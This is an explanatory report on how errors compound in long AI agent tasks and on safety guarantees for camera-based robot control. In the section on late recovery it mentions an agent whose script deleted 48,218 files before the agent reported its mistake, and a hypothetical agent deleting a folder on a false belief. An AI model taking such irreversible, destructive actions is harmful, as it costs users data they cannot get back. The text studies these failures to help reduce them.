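An agent that accepts a false report of "500 of 500 copied" at step 3 may still rely on it at step 300. The simplest model of a long task ignores this because it treats the steps as independent, as the earlier estimate of irreversible losses did. Unlike that estimate, it assumes that any error ruins the task. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of completing T steps without an error is (1 − ε)ᵀ, or about 37% for 100 steps at an error rate of 1%.

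Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find H, the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

H = ln s / ln(1 − ε).

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At an error rate of 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows tasks ten times as long, even though it looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps.

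Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. One mistake may make the next more likely, which would make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. An agent may also correct its mistakes, which would make long tasks easier than predicted.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Researchers in imitation learning studied the first problem long before language-model agents existed. Here, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. Language models also start out as imitation learners, because they first learn to continue text that people wrote.

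Suppose a policy trained to imitate an expert makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert recorded. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its losses over a task of T steps can grow with T² instead of T. This can happen because the recordings contain only situations that the expert got into. For example, a driving policy that drifts towards the edge of the road gets a camera view that isn't in the recordings, so it may fail to steer back.

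An informal derivation takes the worst case. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε. If the policy then gets every remaining step wrong, a first mistake at step 1 costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most

ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, this is about five mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. Doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the total.

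Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as εT² and point to problems where losses really do grow this fast. They also introduce a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy first learns from the expert's recordings and then tries the task itself. The expert marks the correct action for each situation the policy reached, the policy learns from the enlarged set of examples, and the cycle repeats. This limits the extra loss to roughly

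u·T·ε.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches, which may be higher than its error rate on the recordings. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and losses grow only in proportion to T. Otherwise, u can grow with T, and the bound is no better than before. The method also needs an expert who can keep answering questions during training, and longer tasks need more rounds of training.

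Developers of language models now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Like DAgger, this exposes the model to the consequences of its own mistakes, so the worst case for pure imitation may not describe current agents well.

Even pure imitation doesn't always lead to quadratic losses. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard choice for language models, which penalises a learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. They analysed the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of its error rate per step. They showed that when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this chance depends on the number of recordings and the complexity of the possible policies, but not directly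 on T. A departure can spoil at most the whole run, so the expected loss grows in proportion to T. The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one policy for all steps. If the expert acts partly at random, losses can again be quadratic.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the errors of a robot trained to imitate an expert can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. This applies when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, even if the system settles by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart using recordings of the expert, where imitating the expert well in one makes the other unstable. The result applies to smooth, simple policies. Planning several actions at once or using recordings that cover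 a wide enough range of situations can avoid the problem. An agent that writes text chooses from a finite set of symbols, and for such choices errors grow at most polynomially.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

These theorems give limits on what can happen. Sinha and colleagues measured how often language models make mistakes over many turns, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. In each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

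A wrong total carries over to all later turns, just as a false belief does. But the models also got worse at the addition itself. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, and accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which suggests that a long context does some harm. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them worse. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning". A possible explanation is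 that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect, and telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results. The thinking models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. An agent doing a real task often has to rely on its earlier conclusions, so thinking may protect it less.

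Written reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. When using it, GPT-5 added up to 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432, with at least 80% accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues then looked for similar failures in more realistic tests, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that agents were repeating or building on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text). These estimates are rough because they come from reading the annotations, and the categories included overly long plans and misjudged progress. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the original cause is still there, not because it sees the mistake in its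 context.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) cover longer runs with tools or multi-step instructions. Mittal analysed 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them small or several years old. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Earlier errors may have caused part of this drop, because in one of the tasks a single wrong edit spoils everything that follows.

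In Mittal's tool-using task, the agent had to follow a chain of links, each visible only after it had inspected the previous one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, so a short test would not have revealed that its success rate fell to 87% with eight links and 13% with sixteen. If its accuracy per link had been the same with sixteen links as with eight, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen.

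Deleting old turns from an agent's context removes its earlier mistakes, but it may also remove the information the agent would need to notice them. Deletion helped in the running-total task, where the model needs only the latest total and the next word. In Mittal's experiments, however, a shortened history made success fall faster as tasks got longer.

### How quickly do agents recover?

Suppose that an agent with a correct belief forms a false one with probability ε at each step, and that an agent with a false belief corrects it with probability ρ. Over a long task, the agent makes corrections as often as errors. If f is the share of steps it spends on a false belief, then

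(1 − f)·ε = f·ρ, so f = ε/(ε + ρ).

| Error rate per step | Recovery rate per step | Average duration of a false belief | Long-run share of steps on a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5 steps | 4.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 50 steps | 33% |
| 1% | 0% | Rest of the task | 100% |

f depends only on the ratio of the error rate to the recovery rate, so doubling the recovery rate helps as much as halving the error rate. An agent that makes few mistakes can still spend much of a long task acting on false beliefs if it is slow to notice its mistakes.

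In October 2026, Li and Cai measured how well Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from errors on two tests of tool use over many turns. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the errors in each run and judged whether the agent later repaired them.

| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Wrong steps the agent later repaired | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
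| Runs with errors in which it repaired all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The 18.7% is the share of errors that the agent repaired before the end of the run, whereas ρ is the recovery rate per step. If ρ is constant and n steps remain after an error, the share repaired is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ten steps remaining, for example, 18.7% corresponds to a ρ of about 2%, which would put this model near the second row of the table above. The errors also include bad plans and wrong tool calls, so recovery from false beliefs alone may be faster or slower. Mittal likewise found that agents rarely recovered once they had gone wrong.

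The evidence on stronger models is less direct. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, but agents still struggled without clear feedback. The thinking models in the running-total task also stayed accurate after earlier errors, which shows that they resisted further mistakes but not that they repaired old ones. None of these studies reports a per-step recovery rate for a leading 2026 model.

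A stronger model may not correct a larger share of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model in the study answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation is that strong models have few simple mistakes left to find. But after correction, only about 5% of the strongest model's answers were wrong, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5.

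Recovery also depends on what an agent can observe. In Tao and Yin's experiment with false tool results, second attempts almost always succeeded when the tool returned correct data and never did when it repeated the false data. An agent's ρ therefore depends on both the agent and its tools. A model that recovers quickly in a coding project with good tests may hardly recover when its only source is an outdated cache.

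### A constant risk, or fine until derailed?

Researchers disagree about how failures are distributed over a long task. Much of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that records how long a skilled person needs for each task, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that METR's results could be explained by a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

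With a constant risk, the task length for 80% success would be 3.1 times shorter than the length for 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after seeing a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve,

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k),

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half of the time. A value of k = 1 means a constant risk, and a smaller value means that the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents were around 0.6.

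| Length of the task | Success with k = 1 | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of h | 93% | 84% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times h | 0.1% | 6% |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't establish that risk falls within a task, because it compares different tasks. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing may therefore be no safer in its second hour. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% risk of failure per step on the easy half of its tasks and a constant 5% risk on the hard half. The average risk at the first step is 2.55%. After 100 steps, almost all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the tasks still running is only 0.13%, a 95% drop, even though the risk never changes within any task.

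*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes instead that task length measures difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. On this view, a two-day task isn't simply two one-day tasks in a row, and the curve contains no information about risk per step.

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others. If it does, the gradual decline in METR's curve comes largely from differences between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, while about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Using these repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that any model's risk of failure falls during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, which include o3 and GPT-5, the risk appeared to rise.

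That rise depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It is also weaker in METR's newer data, where it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. And because METR never tests the same task at several lengths, the apparent rise could just mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. Sinha et al. and Mittal both varied the length of the same kind of task and found that error rates rose within a run, but mostly for older models or models that didn't think before answering.

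Chen and colleagues find it useful to start by assuming that errors are independent, but they say the evidence doesn't confirm this. They point to Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the context window filling up. From this and similar findings, they conclude that a long run tends either to go fine or to derail catastrophically, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

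Outcomes are all-or-nothing in both METR's data and Vending-Bench. In METR's data, they depend largely on the task, so one run is a fairly good guide to how an agent will do on that task again. But in Vending-Bench the same model sometimes does well and sometimes breaks down on the same task, which makes one good run weak evidence that the next will go well.

Even if the risk of error is the same at every step, some runs can also derail while others go well. Suppose an agent forms a false belief in 1% of its steps, corrects nine out of ten of these beliefs within a few steps, and never corrects the rest. In a 100-step task, about one run in ten will contain a false belief that lasts until the end, while most other runs will have only brief errors. Self-conditioning could widen this difference between runs, because a false belief that leads to further mistakes becomes harder to correct.

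### When recovery comes too late

Recovering from an error corrects the agent's belief but doesn't undo the actions it already took. If an agent deletes a folder because it believes the copy is complete and then finds that the copy is missing twenty files, its belief is now correct, but those files are gone unless somebody has a backup.

In this case, u, the added loss from one wrong action in Ross and colleagues' bound, can grow with the length of the task. An expert who took over after the deletion would lack the same twenty files and, if every later step needed them, would fail at all of those steps too. Foster and colleagues use a similar quantity, the recoverability parameter, for the most loss that a single wrong action can add when the expert acts from then on.

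The recovery model can include irreversible actions. Let h now be the probability, at each step on a false belief, that the agent does something irreversible because of it. If the agent acts before it has a chance to correct itself in that step, the probability that it does irreversible harm before it recovers is

h / (h + (1 − h)·ρ).

With h = 2%, this is 9% for a recovery rate of 20% and about 51% for a recovery rate of 2%. Faster recovery shortens the time in which a false belief can do damage, but each new false belief brings another chance of harm, so the total chance of harm still grows over the task.

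| Recovery rate per step | Share of steps on a false belief, without irreversible actions | Chance of irreversible harm within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 59% |
| 2% | 33% | 99% |

Both rows use illustrative values of 1% for the error rate per step and 2% for h. The agent in the first row has a correct picture of the world more than 95% of the time, but it does irreversible harm in more than half of its long tasks.

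A high recovery rate per step does not help if the damage happens within a single step. In September 2026, one script had already deleted 48,218 files by the time the agent reported its mistake.

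## When does a limit on perception error keep a robot safe?

A robot that steers by camera runs in a closed loop, like an agent that calls tools, so one error about its position can lead to others. Control engineers have found conditions under which these errors stay small no matter how long the robot runs. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni and colleagues proved what they believed to be the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

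### A camera as an imperfect sensor

Control engineers usually write the true state as x instead of s. For a car, x might contain its position and speed. The camera produces an image, and a learned program called the perception map turns the image into a measurement

y = Cx + e.

The matrix C picks out the part of the state that the image shows, such as the position, and e is the error. Dean and colleagues assume that the image shows the scene correctly, so e comes from misreading the image.

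The perception map learns from images taken at known states. It tends to be accurate near those states and less accurate elsewhere, which three numbers describe:

- R₀ is the largest error at the training states themselves.
- S is the most that the error can grow per unit of distance from a training state.
- r is the distance within which S holds.

At a distance D from a training state, the error is therefore at most S·D + R₀.

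To estimate S, engineers collect extra images around each training state and look for the steepest rise in the error. The true maximum may lie between two samples, so they have to add a margin, which shrinks as the samples get denser. Dense sampling requires many images when the state has many components. A grid with ten values for each component has 100 points for two components and 10,000 for four.

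The controller also has a gain, ‖Φ_xe‖, which is the largest deviation that measurement errors of size 1 can cause. Suppose a cart moves 20% further from its target at every step unless the controller acts, and the controller pushes it back by 70% of the measured distance. With perfect measurements, the distance halves at every step, because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. If the camera is always off by 10 cm in the same direction, the cart settles 14 cm from the target. No other pattern of errors up to 10 cm moves the cart further away in the long run, so the gain is 1.4.

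### Small errors that stay small

Let d be the distance that the robot would stray from the training states with perfect measurements, for example because its route differs from the ones in the training data. Two limits then hold:

error ≤ S·(deviation) + R₀

deviation ≤ d + gain·(error).

This looks circular. Small errors keep the robot near known states, and the errors are small because the robot is near known states. But the robot's present state depends only on earlier measurements, so the argument can proceed one step at a time. Suppose no deviation so far has exceeded D. Then no error so far has exceeded S·D + R₀, and the next deviation is at most d + gain·(S·D + R₀). If that is no more than D, the limit also holds at the next step, and at every step after it. The smallest D that works is

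D = (d + gain·R₀) / (1 − S·gain).

This requires S·gain, the **loop gain**, to be less than 1. The loop gain is the largest share of a deviation that can return after one trip through the camera and the controller. With a loop gain of 0.4, an extra deviation of 10 cm can cause at most 4 cm more on the next trip, then 1.6 cm, and so on, so the total is finite. With a loop gain of 1 or more, the total has no limit.

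D must also be no larger than r, because S is only valid within that distance. Rearranging this requirement gives the condition in Dean and colleagues' Theorem 4.2:

gain ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + R₀/r).

Putting D into the first limit gives the largest possible error:

error ≤ (S·d + R₀) / (1 − S·gain).

The printed theorem omits the S in front of d. Without it, the limit is looser than necessary when S is below 1 and too low when S is above 1.

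### The same camera with four controllers

Suppose S = 0.2, R₀ = 0.1, r = 1 and d = 0.3, with all distances in metres. The condition then allows gains up to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

| Gain | Loop gain | Largest deviation | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.83 m | 0.27 m |
| 3 | 0.6 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 5 | 1.0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

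With a gain of 2, a deviation of 0.3 m allows an error of 0.16 m. That error allows a deviation of 0.62 m, which allows an error of 0.22 m. The increases keep getting smaller, and the deviation never passes 0.83 m. With a gain of 5, the first error of 0.16 m already allows a deviation of 1.1 m, which is outside the area where anyone has measured S.

The guarantee fails for different reasons in the last two rows. With a gain of 3, the formula gives a deviation of 1.5 m, which is finite but larger than r. Engineers could restore the guarantee by collecting more images and showing that S = 0.2 holds up to 1.5 m. With a gain of 5, a larger training area wouldn't help, and engineers would need a better camera or a different controller.

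All four rows describe the same camera and perception map, so a limit on perception error isn't enough to show that a robot is safe. We also need to know how strongly the controller reacts to errors. A robot without a safety guarantee may still avoid crashing, because the real errors may be much milder than the worst case.

### Leaving the training data

Dean and colleagues tested their condition in two simulations where a controller had to follow a repeating path using only images. The first used images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and the second used dashboard camera images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The motion was much simpler than a real car's, because the position along each axis responded independently to the controller's commands.

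The driving test used two perception maps. One was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and the other compared each new image with about 200 reference images taken at known positions.

They used two standard methods, LQG and L1 control, to design controllers with and without the condition on the gain. LQG minimises the average cost under random noise, while L1 control minimises the worst deviation under errors of limited size. In 200 runs for each setting, the controllers designed without the condition drove the system away from the training data until perception failed. Those that met the condition kept the system close to that data.

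The failure of ordinary L1 control is more surprising, because that method is already designed for the worst case. But it assumes the worst error has a fixed size, and here the error grew as the car left familiar territory.

The published results show medians and quartiles, so readers can learn little from them about the worst runs. The tests had no obstacles, and a run counted as a success if the car stayed near the planned path. The theory assumes that errors grow gradually, but comparing images can fail abruptly when the program finds no good match. The robust controllers still worked with this method, perhaps because they kept the car where matches were easy to find.

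### Is the condition too strict?

Designing for the worst case can reduce performance by guarding against errors that never happen, and Dean and colleagues call robust control "notoriously conservative". But they proved that, for some systems, a weaker condition would not be enough. In those systems, once the gain reaches 1/S, some pattern of errors with slope S prevents the robot from settling at its target.

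The cart is a simple example. Its gain is 1.4, so S has to be less than 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

| Camera | S | Loop gain | Distance from the target after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates the distance by 50% | 0.5 | 0.70 | Shrinks by 15% |
| Understates the distance by 80% | 0.8 | 1.12 | Grows by 6% |
| Overstates the distance by 80% | 0.8 | 1.12 | Shrinks by 94% |

The second camera shows why the condition is necessary. It reports only a fifth of the distance, so the controller pushes back by 14% while the cart drifts away by 20%. The third camera has the same S, so the condition rules it out too, even though it works very well because its errors make the controller push harder. An engineer who knows only S has to reject both cameras, but could safely use the third if they also knew the direction of its errors.

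A controller that only pushes the cart back by a fixed share of the measured distance cannot bring the gain below 1.2. Dean and colleagues found a general trade-off between following the path closely and being insensitive to measurement errors.

### One bad point

The error limit also has to hold at every state the robot might reach. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, give an example of a system that, like the cart, drifts away without control. Its perception is perfect throughout a region except at one point, where the reading is zero. They choose a route that leads to this point. The false reading sends the system to the edge of the region, where perception stops working, and it then drifts away without limit. The average error over the region is zero, so a test of average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

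This exact case wouldn't occur in practice, because the route would have to pass through a single point. A small area where the readings are bad is more realistic, and a robot that follows the same route every day may cross that area each time.

If the error is at most ε everywhere in a region of radius r, Dean and Recht's condition is simple:

ε ≤ (r − r_max) / gain,

where r_max is the furthest the robot would go with perfect perception. Suppose the region has a radius of 10 m, the route goes up to 8 m from the centre and the gain is 4. The robot has 2 m to spare, so the error can be at most 0.5 m.

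Proving such a limit takes a lot of data. In Dean and Recht's analysis, the guaranteed bound on lost performance shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p is the number of quantities to read from the image. Halving that bound takes about 64 times as many samples when p = 2 and about 1,000 times as many when p = 6.

### A safety margin that allows for error

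A robot that stays near its training data can still hit a wall. To rule out specific dangers like this, engineers use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller must choose actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when it is already small. For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. With α(h) = h, measured in metres and seconds, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s from 3 m away, at 0.5 m/s from half a metre away, and not at all once it touches the wall.

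Software can apply this rule as a filter. The main controller proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. But the filter needs the true state, and the robot has only an estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore tightened the rule. If the estimate is off by at most ε, the action u must satisfy

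L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε·(ℓ_f + ℓ_α + ℓ_g·‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The first term, L_f h, is the rate at which the margin would change without any action, and L_g h·u is the action's effect on that rate. The constants ℓ_f, ℓ_α and ℓ_g are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h, so the ε term allows for the largest effect a measurement error could have. When ε = 0, the condition reduces to the ordinary rule.

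For the robot at the wall, whose action is its speed, the only nonzero constant is ℓ_α = 1, so the rule becomes u ≥ −(x̂ − ε). If the camera reads 3 m and may be off by 0.2 m, the robot may approach at up to 2.8 m/s, as if the wall were 0.2 m closer than the reading.

In most systems, the effect of an action also depends on the state. Suppose a robot is heading for a pole and can't tell whether the pole is slightly to its left or right. Turning left helps if the pole is on the right and hurts if it is on the left. The term ℓ_g·‖u‖ accounts for this by reducing the guaranteed margin more for larger actions. If ε·ℓ_g is at least the size of L_g h(x̂), acting more strongly can't improve that margin, and the rule holds only if the robot would be safe without doing anything.

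This gives a limit on how much error the method can tolerate:

ε < max{ ‖L_g h(x̂)‖/ℓ_g , (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (ℓ_f + ℓ_α) }.

For a limit on perception error to keep a robot safe, either the robot's actions must still have a predictable effect despite the error, or the robot must already be safe enough that it doesn't need to act. The amount of error it can tolerate varies from state to state, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues suggest collecting more training images in states where that amount is small.

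### The Segway test

The method was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe set limited its pitch angle and how fast that angle could change. In the first test, every measurement of the angle was off by a constant 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust filter.

In the second test, a learned model estimated the Segway's position and angle from camera images. It was trained on 800 images labeled using a noisy sensor. The filter again assumed an error of at most 0.2, and again only the robust version kept the Segway safe. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly over this limit, so the proof didn't strictly cover the run. Because the method is cautious, a small excess doesn't necessarily cause an accident.

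Both tests compare single runs from the same starting point, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of sample states, so the true constants could be larger.

### When no action satisfies the rule

Sometimes no available action meets the tightened inequality. Suppose the robot at the wall reads a distance of 0.1 m with a possible error of 0.2 m. The rule requires it to back away at 0.1 m/s, which is impossible if it can't reverse.

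If the filter returned no solution, the robot would have no command. In practice, engineers add a slack variable δ, which lets the controller miss the requirement by δ in exchange for a heavy penalty. The robot at the wall would stop, with δ = 0.1. This is the best it can do, but it may already have touched the wall. The guarantee no longer holds in its original form, although a small δ should mean the robot leaves the safe set only slightly, if at all.

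A control barrier function that works with perfect measurements may not work as a measurement-robust one, as Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. A suitable function becomes harder to find as the error grows, and may not exist. They compared several alternatives on a simulated quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) that had to fly around an obstacle from 1,000 starting states. The table gives the results at the higher of the two error levels they reported.

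| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% |
| Fixed allowance for error, small | 15.5% | 0% |
| Fixed allowance for error, large | 3.8% | 0% |
| Allowance that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% |
| One action that is safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% |
| Worst case for the drift only | 0% | 0% |
| Learned allowance | 0% | 0% |

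The first four filters became less safe as the error grew. Increasing the fixed allowance helped, but only up to a point. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), which introduced this type of filter, warns that a very large allowance makes the controller's commands change sharply when the state changes slightly. The paper also proves that the original safe set stays safe only for small errors.

The fifth filter had no unsafe runs, but sometimes didn't reach the goal in time. It needs one action that works wherever the robot might be, and near an obstacle there may be no such action on either side. Rober and colleagues designed the sixth filter, which uses the worst case for how the robot drifts but treats the estimate as correct when predicting the effect of an action. After choosing an action, it can check whether treating the estimate as correct was justified.

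The learned filter imitates the sixth filter and then practises in simulation. It was the faster of Rober and colleagues' two designs and had no unsafe runs, but it has no formal guarantee. They also tested it on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided all obstacles in ten out of ten trials with the learned filter and in seven out of ten with an ordinary barrier function. The researchers knew about both errors beforehand and chose the filter's error limit to cover them, which gave it an advantage.

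### Where does the error limit come from?

All these guarantees assume a limit on the error, usually estimated from data. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, note that a fixed ε can fail when a camera image is unlike the training images, because the true error may be far larger. Their filter increases ε when the perception system appears uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to train, say, five neural networks on the same task and see how much their outputs differ. In simulations, the filter kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe in unfamiliar conditions. But it only helps if the measured uncertainty rises with the error. If all five networks make the same mistake, their outputs will still match, and the filter will keep ε small even if the error is large.

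Another approach is to let the error limit vary from place to place and plan the route around that. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends Dean, Matni and colleagues' kind of analysis to systems with more complicated motion. In one simulation, an overhead camera watches a car cross a parking lot, and something blocks its view of the middle. The planned route goes around the blocked area, where the error limit is high, although a direct route would be shorter.

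The error limit was calibrated on sample images and checked at 500 other states. It held at 91.4% of them with 50 calibration samples and at 99% with 500 or more. The car reached its goal in 98.5% of 750 runs and broke a constraint in 1.6%, compared with 6.5% for a planner that assumed perfect measurements. The proof shows that constraints always hold if the error limits do, so the remaining violations suggest that some limit or other assumption failed. In a simulation with a quadrotor, neither planner broke any constraints, so allowing for errors doesn't always make a visible difference. A real wheeled robot completed three runs in an office without a collision.

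More data can't always produce a useful limit. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, describe perception systems that give the same reading for very different states. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the robot must turn left at the end of one and right at the end of the other. A controller that relies only on the current image can't be right in both. When Sun and colleagues' method can't find a safe controller for this reason, it lists the readings that caused the problem, so engineers know where the robot needs a better sensor.

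## Why can accurate perception still lead to unsafe actions?

The guarantees for robots limit the largest error in any state the robot might reach. Developers more often measure an average, such as the share of images a network classifies correctly. An average counts all errors equally, but a robot's planner reacts strongly to some errors and not at all to others.

### When a small error matters more than a large one

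*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) separates the part of a perception error that affects the planner's choice from the part that doesn't. In its example, a car 2 m wide drives along the middle of a road 6 m wide. A traffic cone stands 2 to 3 m left of the middle, out of the car's way. The planner can drive on or brake hard, with a penalty of 10 for hitting the cone and 5 for braking hard.

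With correct perception, the expected penalty for driving on is 0, so the car drives on. If perception places the cone 0 to 1 m left of the middle, an error of 2 m, the expected penalty rises to 10 and the car brakes unnecessarily. If perception instead places the cone 2 to 3 m right of the middle, the error is 5 m, but the cone still appears to be out of the way, so the car drives on.

Let p(x) be the true probability that the cone is at position x, q(x) the probability according to perception, and U(a, x) the value of action a if the cone is there. The error changes the planner's preference for driving on over braking by

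Σₓ (q(x) − p(x)) · (U(drive on, x) − U(brake, x)).

The 2 m error changes the preference from +5 to −5, but the 5 m error doesn't change it. A score based on average distance would rank the 5 m error as worse.

Li and Yang also warn against judging an error by how much it changes the car's path. A slight swerve into a real cone is much worse than a wide detour around an imaginary one.

### High scores before a crash

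In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for errors that barely lower a perception score but make a simulated car crash. They tested two planners in CARLA. The first chooses its path by optimisation, and had to overtake a stationary car, turn left and turn right. The second follows a lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, and had to follow a car moving at constant speed and a car that overtook a stationary one.

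They used the nuScenes detection score, a common measure for detectors in self-driving cars. It combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it describes them, and a perfect detector scores 1. They also used a variant that penalises the longest unbroken period in which the detector misses an object, because tracking software can usually bridge short gaps.

The search first hid one vehicle at a time from the planner for the whole drive, to find out which vehicles the planner needed to see to avoid a crash. For each of those vehicles, the search then shortened the time it was hidden until that was barely long enough to cause a crash. Finally, it made random changes, such as restoring some of the missing detections with small errors in position and angle. It kept a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed.

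The table shows the crashes it found when it tried to maximise the variant score.

| Scenario | Missed detections | Successful detections | Average position error | Standard score | Variant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Follow an overtaking car | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Overtake | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Turn right | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
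| Turn left | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Even with most of the errors that caused crashes, perception scored better than 99% of a leading detector's results on real recordings. In the left turn, the car crashed after a single missed detection, with an average position error of 12 cm. The errors mostly occurred when the car was close to another vehicle. Some shifted that vehicle's apparent position a little further each time, which misled the tracking software.

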